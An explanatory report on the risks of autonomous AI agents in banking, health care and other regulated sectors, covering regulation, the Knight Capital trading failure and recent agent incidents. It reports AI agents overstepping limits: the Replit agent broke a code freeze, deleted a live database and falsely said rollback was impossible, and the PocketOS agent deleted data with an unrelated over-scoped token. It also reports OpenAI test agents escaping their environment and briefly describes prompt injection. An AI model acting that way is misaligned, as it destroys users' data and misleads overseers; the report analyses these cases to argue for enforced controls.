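# Risks of autonomous AI agents in finance, health care and other regulated sectors

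## What autonomous agents, regulated sectors and incident reports are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a payment system, a database or prescribing software. Banks, health services and vehicle operators now let agents do things that used to require a licensed or accountable person, such as releasing a payment, renewing a prescription or driving a passenger across a city. Some of the risks are common to all software, which can fail or be hacked. Others come from delegation, because an agent can misinterpret what someone wanted and complete the wrong task before anyone checks. The size of these risks is hard to judge because most public knowledge comes from reports of single incidents, which rarely include how many times the same system worked without trouble.

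### The agent loop

An agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

Anthropic's example is an expense claim. An employee gives the agent the goal of filing the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to read each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, pick a category and submit the claim. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, here the company's expense software. The software sends back a result. If the result flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may work out that it lacks the cap amount and ask whether it should open the company's expense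 policy. It can then change its plan based on what it reads, without anyone having written a step for rejected hotel bills.

An autonomous agent has four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. The tools connect the model to other software, and the environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach. A fault in any of these parts can cause harm, so an agent can be unsafe even if its model is well trained.

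*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, distinguishes agents from systems that only look things up. An agent also uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task of several steps.

Older automation, such as a standing order at a bank or a script that files invoices, also differs from an agent in that it follows branches somebody wrote in advance. When it meets a case without a branch, it stops or makes the same mistake every time. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can handle an unusual hotel bill but can also take a step that nobody would have approved. The distinction is not sharp. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, notes that software agents running on fixed rules are nothing new, and that most agents in companies today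 mix fixed rules with some autonomy. The DRCF paper uses a broad definition that covers any algorithmic system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, including automated trading programs and driverless cars. These systems belong in the same discussion because their decisions take effect without a person agreeing first, which is the property that matters most for harm.

### Autonomy, permissions and reversibility

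Agents differ in how much they do without a person's approval. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, uses four levels to describe this.

| Autonomy level | What the person does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Starts each exchange and decides what to do with the output | Drafts a reply to a landlord, which the tenant edits and sends |
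| Approval-gated | Confirms each consequential action | Fills in a bank transfer and waits for the account holder to confirm it |
| Semi-autonomous | Hands over a bounded task and does not approve the single steps | Books a train and a hotel for one weekend within a set budget |
| Fully autonomous | Sets the system running and may check on it later | Watches energy prices all year and switches supplier when a cheaper tariff appears |

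Kumar and colleagues assign the level of autonomy by what the agent did in the event, regardless of how it was marketed. One of their examples of full autonomy is a posting bot that only chose and published text in response to what it monitored. It received that label because no person intervened between the choice and the publication.

Other scales exist, and they define some terms differently. The DRCF uses "operator" to mean a system that completes a bounded job once someone has authorised it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it to mean the human, who directs the work at the lowest of five levels while the agent helps on request.

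None of these scales measures how capable the system is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and very little power, while one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more power and less autonomy. A more advanced model is therefore not automatically riskier. A bank that lets a crude program release payments of any size has taken on more risk than a bank whose far better model can only draft letters for staff to sign. US bank examiners have a new framework that takes a similar approach. It allows a bank to classify risk by consequences and human oversight rather than technical sophistication, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

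Those two banks differ in permission scope, which is the data and accounts an agent's credentials let it reach and the actions they let it take. IMDA treats permission scope separately from autonomy. It distinguishes between agents that work only in a sealed test environment, inside the company's own systems, or on outside services as well. It also separates permission to read a record from permission to change it. An agent that controls a browser has an especially wide scope because it can do anything there that a person could do by clicking and typing.

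Scope also limits what an attacker can gain. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user. Even then, the agent can do only what its credentials allow.

The stakes also depend on reversibility, which is whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action. Deleting a bad draft costs nothing. Recalling a payment may take weeks and may fail, and nobody can undo a dose a patient has swallowed.

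Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible. These figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals because they cover one provider, Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, with finance making up a few per cent at most.

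### Human in the loop, human on the loop

A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Many deployments combine the two. In one arrangement IMDA describes, the agent works alone until it reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount, and then must ask for human approval.

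Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when reviewers must give it often. A reviewer who clears hundreds of requests in a row at two seconds each is not really checking them. The DRCF paper warns of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of reading requests and start agreeing automatically. IMDA worries about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine that is usually right, and suggests that firms track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

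People also shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The company concludes that good oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, but not to approve every action.

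That seems reasonable for code, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but less so for payments. Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, observes in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, that agents work at machine speed while assurance happens at human speed. If a transfer settles in seconds, the person monitoring the agent can only try to get the money back. Monitoring therefore suits actions that someone can easily reverse, and approval in advance suits the rest.

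### What makes a setting regulated

A regulated setting is one in which the law requires a licence, approval, set conduct or reporting, and sets out who is responsible for failures. Licensing limits who may do the work; doctors and banks, for example, both need licences. Approval rules apply to products, such as a medical device that a regulator must clear before anyone sells it. Conduct duties govern how firms and professionals treat people day to day. Record-keeping lets investigators reconstruct what happened, and reporting rules require firms to tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

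All of this still applies when an agent does the work. The DRCF has four members: Ofcom, which regulates communications; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms; and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law. In a joint discussion paper, which they state is not policy, all four agree that agents fall within existing UK regimes and that an agent's autonomy does not remove the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law.

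The paper describes an imagined retailer whose agent recommends products, changes orders and issues refunds within spending limits. This one agent can fall under four regulators. If it offers store credit or insurance, the FCA's rules may apply. If it makes credit decisions on its own, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it searches other shops' websites for a substitute product, it could count as a regulated search service under Ofcom's rules. A wrongly refused refund is a matter for the CMA.

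The FCA has written no special requirements for financial firms that use agents. A firm whose agent gives financial advice has to consider whether it has permission to give it, as it would with human advisers. It is also still subject to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm. The ICO wants organisations to keep records, including the reasons for decisions, and to give the human involved real power to step in.

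The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Consumer law is legally binding, but the guidance that explains it is not, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

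There is a practical case for leaving the duty with the firm, which chose to deploy the agent and decided what it could reach. The agent itself has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine. Finding out whose mistake it was remains difficult. The DRCF paper refers to a "many hands problem", in which one company supplies the model, another builds the system, a third puts it to use, and an error in one agent can spread through others before anyone sees it. Customers may struggle to work out which organisation to complain to.

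Governments also differ on when to intervene. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the European Union's AI Act places obligations on high-risk systems before deployment, whereas the UK relies more on enforcement after harm occurs, together with guidance and supervised testing. The UK approach depends heavily on someone noticing and reporting the harm.

### Incidents and rates

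People use "incident" for very different things. In the strict sense, an incident is an event in which a system's behaviour harmed a real party, such as when an agent pays a stranger and the customer loses the money. If the bank's payment limit blocks the transfer, the same error is a near miss. A demonstrated vulnerability is a weakness that a researcher has shown to be exploitable, with no real party harmed.

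In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. The paper on the attack called it a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated only, because no source documents harm to a customer. The demonstration is strong evidence that such an attack could work, but it doesn't indicate how often such attacks harm anyone.

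In a no-adversary failure, an agent fails during ordinary use with no attacker involved, for example by running a destructive command that nobody asked for. Tests that only simulate attacks will miss these cases.

Even a careful count of incidents must be divided by a measure of use, called the exposure denominator, to give a rate. The denominator might be miles for cars, prescriptions for a pharmacy agent or transactions for a bank. Suppose a large clinic's agent renews a million prescriptions and makes ten harmful errors, while a small clinic's agent renews ten thousand and makes two. The large clinic has five times as many incidents, but the small clinic's rate is twenty times higher, at one in 5,000 compared with one in 100,000.

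The count can also mislead because it depends on how events become public. Journalists tend to cover dramatic failures, and researchers publish the weaknesses they went looking for. A sector with mandatory reporting may look more dangerous than one without it only because more of its failures are recorded. Kumar and colleagues add that controls that work are seldom reported. Aviation has had the same problem for decades. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for flight safety problems and states that its reports cannot show how often such problems occur in total or give a stable trend.

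Interpreting an absence of incidents also requires knowing how many cases the agent handled. If an agent harmed one patient in every hundred on average, it would have about a 5% chance of harming no one in 300 independent cases. A trial of that size with no incidents would therefore make a rate much above 1% unlikely, but it could not show whether the rate was one in a thousand or one in a million.

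## Knight Capital's automated trading failure of 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million because its trading software sent millions of unintended orders. The software contained no AI and followed fixed rules, but it could commit the firm's money without a person approving each trade. It failed in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

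### An old function left in the router

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Some of its orders went through SMARS, an automated router that received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's systems and sent each one to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. Nobody approved the child orders one by one, so the router was fully autonomous on the four-level scale, although it had a narrow range of choices.

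SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While it was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the router when the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The function could no longer stop the router when an order was filled, but this did no harm for seven years because nothing switched it on.

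In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes/no marker on an order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if the old code was gone from all eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

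### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. As SMARS processed some early orders, another Knight system began sending emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

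When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

At the opening, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an internal account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits or raise automatic alarms, and lagged when volumes were high. Staff were monitoring the system as it traded but had very little practical ability to intervene.

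The technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left Power Peg active on those servers too, so more parent orders set off the same runaway trading.

During about 45 minutes of unintended trading, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

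The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

Very little of this trading could be reversed. According to the trade publication The Trade, the exchange's owner reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. A company can sometimes restore a deleted production database from a backup, but Knight had to close its positions at whatever prices it could get. The next day Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had done so, at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Its third-quarter results, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch* (2012), put the loss at $461.1 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of unintended trading. That figure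 includes later related costs, which probably explains why the SEC's figure is higher than Knight's first one.

The loss nearly ended the firm. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its ability to keep operating. Several investors supplied $400 million under an agreement signed five days after the failure. Knight's shares had lost three-quarters of their value in two days, the Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the firm merged that year with Getco, a rival that had helped bail it out.

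### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) less than two years earlier to prevent this kind of failure. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system to check orders before they reach the market.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained why checking orders after they are placed is too late. Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each, at 1,000 orders a second, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes staff might take to notice. Pre-trade control software can block such orders automatically.

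The SEC also worried about "naked" access, in which a broker let customers trade under its identity with no pre-trade checks. Some brokers relied on a customer's assurance that it had its own controls. The rule therefore requires brokers to keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets them assign some duties to another registered broker.

The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) sets two main financial limits. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take total exposure past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also reject orders that have unreasonable prices or sizes, or that look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had breached both of these requirements and several others.

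| Duty under the rule | What the SEC found at Knight |
| --- | --- |
| Block orders that would exceed a capital threshold | Some trading groups had position limits, but no firm-wide threshold could stop orders automatically |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check stood between SMARS and the market, and a cap on prices did not cover the 212 orders |
| Maintain controls that suit the risks of the business | SMARS had no written procedure for installing code, and staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
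| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete, and partly wrong, into the summer of 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight did not breach the requirement for exclusive control, because it owned both the router and the limits, but it had not connected them. It knew how to build an automatic cut-off, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when losses passed a limit.

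Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It was the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a far stronger incentive to install cut-offs than the fine.

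Exchanges also have automatic cut-offs. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012) that circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply and had helped to limit the damage. These breakers respond to prices, however, so only the broker's own limit could have detected that the firm was running out of money.

Brokers still get these limits wrong. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, describes firms that set no reasonable pre-trade limits and firms that leave certain types of order out of their checks, much as Knight's price cap left out orders for the opening auction. Others let an exchange set thresholds for them, or raise a limit for the day without making sure it is reset. In Europe, the markets regulator ESMA (2026) has issued a briefing on algorithmic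 trading, which also touches on AI, because national supervisors had diverged on pre-trade controls and testing, among other things.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence for what happened inside Knight is strong. The SEC could compel the firm to hand over records, and it traced the fault from a code change in 2005 to individual servers and emails in 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so nobody tested them at a contested hearing. But Knight also said that newly installed software caused the erroneous orders, and its loss figures are close to the SEC's.

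There is much less evidence on why people acted as they did. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by the web operations engineer John Allspaw, argues that the SEC's order shows which rules Knight broke and should not be used to explain the accident. The SEC did not record why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, or whether staff had received similar emails before and learned to ignore them. Allspaw also defends the attempted fix, on the grounds that going back to the last working version is a normal response when new software malfunctions and looks foolish only to someone who already knows about Power Peg.

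He is right about the fix, and about hindsight more generally. The SEC stated that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, but a second technician might have missed the same server. His argument is weaker for the missing capital threshold because, as one reader replied under the post, the SEC had prescribed that control in advance. The threshold would also have limited the loss whatever the cause, since it did not depend on anyone finding the fault.

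The order describes one event at one firm and does not report how often Knight or its competitors had installed new trading code without trouble, so it gives no failure rate. The SEC's 2010 remark that trading errors occurred "with some regularity" and FINRA's list of failings do not give one either. The Knight case is therefore good evidence of how much a system with no working limit can lose in 45 minutes, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely such a loss is.

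### What could recur with an AI agent

An AI agent with the same permissions as SMARS could have made an equally expensive mistake, because much of the failure had little to do with the kind of software Knight used. Any system that can spend a firm's money needs an external limit that automatically rejects actions that exceed it.

SMARS kept trading because it received no signal that the orders were complete. An AI agent that pays an invoice and receives no confirmation could similarly pay it again. A check for duplicates catches both errors if it runs outside the agent.

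The Power Peg function remained available for nine years after Knight stopped using it. A firm might likewise stop using one of an AI agent's tools but leave the agent's access in place, and a new model or a reworded instruction could then lead the agent to use that tool. Going back to an earlier version carries the same risk as it did at Knight if the earlier version contains the fault. Staff therefore need to be able to disconnect an agent first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

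Other parts of the failure depended on fixed code. The reused flag did damage because each server followed its program literally, and it triggered the same fault on the same server every time, which made the failure easier to reconstruct. This consistency also meant that a single test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, so one successful test is weaker evidence that it will work reliably. FINRA lists the risk that an agent will act beyond the authority its user meant to give it, and warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace or explain. SMARS did no such reasoning, and investigators could find the cause of the failure in its code.

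Unlike SMARS, an AI agent might detect from the results of its actions that an order was already complete, and stop. This could prevent some errors that fixed code would repeat thousands of times, but it is not a safe substitute for a hard limit.

Pre-trade limits would also be less effective against some of an agent's mistakes. Knight's orders were easy to recognise as errors because they were duplicates and came in enormous numbers. An agent that misunderstands a client's instructions might place a single order of normal size at a fair price for the wrong shares. That order would pass every check on price, size, duplication and capital. A capital threshold would still limit the total loss if the agent kept making such mistakes, but catching the first one would require a person or another system to compare the order with the client's instructions.

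## Two incidents at technology firms and how banks reacted

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database at SaaStr, a company that runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. A year later, experimental OpenAI agents broke into outside systems during a test. Several US banks have since tightened the controls on their own agents, mainly in response to the OpenAI event. But the SaaStr deletion and a similar one in 2026 are better reasons for most of those controls.

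### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, used an agent from the software company Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. He described what he wanted in plain English and the agent wrote and ran the code, a practice known as vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the events from his daily posts about the project. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. By the next day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and then he found the database was gone.

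The agent had far more access than the job needed. According to SaaStr's account, development, where programmers try things out, shared a single database with production, the live version that holds real records. Lemkin's team had not realised this.

Lemkin had also announced a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent was therefore nominally approval-gated, but it was semi-autonomous in practice because the freeze existed only as text in a conversation and Replit's system could not block a command that broke it. After some of its database queries came back empty during the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

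The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. This was false, and the rollback worked when Lemkin used it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The technology news site The Stack had less sympathy for Lemkin, because Replit's public quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

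The agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion, because data that someone can restore with a few clicks is still lost if the person in charge believes it cannot be restored and gives up. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the answer. A bank or hospital in the same position should check its logs and backup systems to find out what it can recover, rather than rely on the agent that caused the problem.

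The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment". Journalists quoted these messages widely, but they are poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. This agent had also just given a confident but wrong answer about the rollback.

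Within days, Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation seems to have lasted, since Replit's current documentation describes the two kinds of database as running on different infrastructure.

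The code freeze problem was harder to fix. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and he wrote that the agent broke another one seconds later. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze either. A freeze that exists only in the prompt depends on the agent obeying it, unlike separate databases, which protect live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

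The central fact does not depend on Lemkin's word, because Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". A chief executive has little reason to admit this about his own product if it is untrue. But most of the detail comes from Lemkin. TechTarget refers to "what appeared to be screenshots" of his chat, and The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also questions whether "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project.

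Accounts differ on some details. In SaaStr's version, Lemkin warned about the freeze eleven times in capital letters, but The Register quotes him using that figure after he described a different error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while an article on Masad's side of the story, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. These differences don't affect the main lesson about access, but they would matter to an investigator deciding who was at fault. Knight Capital's regulator could demand the firm's internal records, but nobody did that here.

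### A second deletion and a disputed outage

A similar failure in April 2026 is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and its infrastructure provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder describes the failure in a long, angry post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

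The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token, a kind of password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too.

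The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who relies on incident databases could easily miss this, because the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which an AI system wrote, lists "significant data loss". That matches Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery. The rental firms lost a working weekend, but the data loss was not permanent.

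Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. They agree that this token gave much more access than the job required, and that Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately.

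Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same command had no such delay. Railway knew about the difference, as an employee explained in a support thread that the 48-hour window covered only the website. The thread, titled *Postgress volume lost*, was about a volume another customer lost eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

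PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but he is right about this, and the Replit freeze failed for the same reason. A 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

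An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is harder to classify. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption. Its account relied on four unnamed people and an internal report that Amazon never released, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon blames "user error", a role with misconfigured access, and says that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region and that no customers asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

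The two explanations are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a destructive step and the misconfigured role may have let the agent carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which is a sensible precaution against mistakes by engineers or agents. This case is too uncertain to count as a confirmed agent failure.

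### What the banks changed

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

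Several banks then set up internal teams to examine their systems. Four months later, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described the changes at some large and mid-sized US banks. The changes apply to agents the banks run themselves; banks were already blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. The table lists the main measures alongside the two database deletions.

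| What banks are doing | Reuters' sources for it | Would it have helped at Replit or PocketOS? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating agents from critical systems | Four | Yes. At Replit, the agent worked directly on the live database |
| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities they allow | Two | Yes. PocketOS's token gave access to the whole account |
| Isolating test environments from daily operations | Two | Yes. In both cases, an agent doing development work could reach live data |
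| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | One | Yes. At PocketOS, the agent found the token in an unrelated file |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One | No. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds |
| Making backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down | One | Not with the deletion itself, though such plans help a firm keep working afterwards |

Banks are also adding agents to their existing identity and access systems. Each agent can then have its own identity, much as an employee does, and the bank can check what that identity is allowed to do and revoke it. This would be an improvement on a token forgotten in a file.

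A limit on running time does very little against a single destructive command, but it is useful against slower failures. An agent that works for hours can accumulate errors or drift from its task, and a time limit forces it to stop so that someone can check the results.

The evidence is moderate. The Reuters report names none of its sources and has only one source for some of the measures. Banks have good reasons not to publicise their security arrangements, but the anonymity means outsiders cannot tell how many banks have made each change or how well the changes work.

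The OpenAI event was probably not the only cause either. In June, a month before the event, The Daily Record (2026) reported that US supervisors were already asking banks what limited their AI systems' behaviour and access to data, and how people oversaw them. If a bank was already preparing answers, the event may only have sped up its work. Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that by October the largest banks were preparing for AI disasters as well as trying to prevent them.

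Many banks were not fully prepared to manage AI risks. When Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for, 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this result, because the survey counted people rather than banks, and a bank may have something in place even in its weakest area. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase described many practices for governing agents as "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry. It added that a bank that buys an agent may depend on the supplier for the information needed to oversee it.

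### Carrying a finding from a test to a bank

The banks drew conclusions about the agents in their own offices from the behavior of an experimental model in a hacking test. This is a large extrapolation because the two settings differ in at least the model, the task, the permissions and the incentives.

Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the unreleased model, which banks could not have been using. It also maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's judgement of its own product, and flagging an action is not the same as stopping it. The gap between released and unreleased models may also close, since a company can turn a research model into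 a product by the following year.

The tasks differ even more. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve hacking problems, so breaking into a computer was close to the assigned work. The agents Anthropic designed for financial firms write credit memos, underwrite loans and check customers' identities, according to National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances*. An agent writing a credit memo has much less reason to attack anything.

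However, a bank may be in a worse position because of the permissions it gives its agents. OpenAI meant to keep its agents away from the internet and its own infrastructure, and the agents had to get around those controls to do harm outside. A bank's agent often needs credentials for real systems to do its job, so it can cause a loss without breaking out of a closed environment. The agents at Replit and PocketOS broke no security barrier, since one had direct access to the live database and the other used a valid token.

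Incentives are the hardest of the four to compare. The OpenAI agents were trying to solve a test, while a bank's agent is trying to complete work, but both pursue a goal that someone else set and can do so in a way nobody wanted. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent which takes an unexpected step towards its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time and can compound if it keeps working inside a bank. For example, an underwriting agent told to clear a backlog of applications might start treating missing documents as if they had arrived.

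The July event shows that agents can exceed the limits their operators set, with no attacker and nobody telling them to, even at a company with a great deal of expertise in AI. The capability should not have been a surprise. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already led Epoch AI, a research organisation, to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. The more useful news for banks was that the controls around the models had failed.

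The hacking test at OpenAI gives no estimate of how often such failures happen in banks, because it counted neither the failures there nor the occasions on which one could have occurred. Even a precise failure rate from the test would not carry over to banks, because different tasks or permissions could raise or lower it by a large and unknown factor.

The coding cases are closer to what a bank's agent does, but without a count of total uses, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate either. Banks also tend to have stricter procedures than small start-ups, which should make such failures rarer. This is only partly reassuring, because Knight Capital, a regulated firm, had no written procedure for installing code on its order router.

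A bank can still act sensibly without knowing the rate. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a loss as large as Knight's $460 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such a loss without the control is above roughly 0.4% a year, or one in 230. The bank only has to judge whether the risk is likely to exceed that threshold, and an example of the failure at a leading AI company is a reason to think it might. Better evidence could come only after a bank has suffered such a loss.

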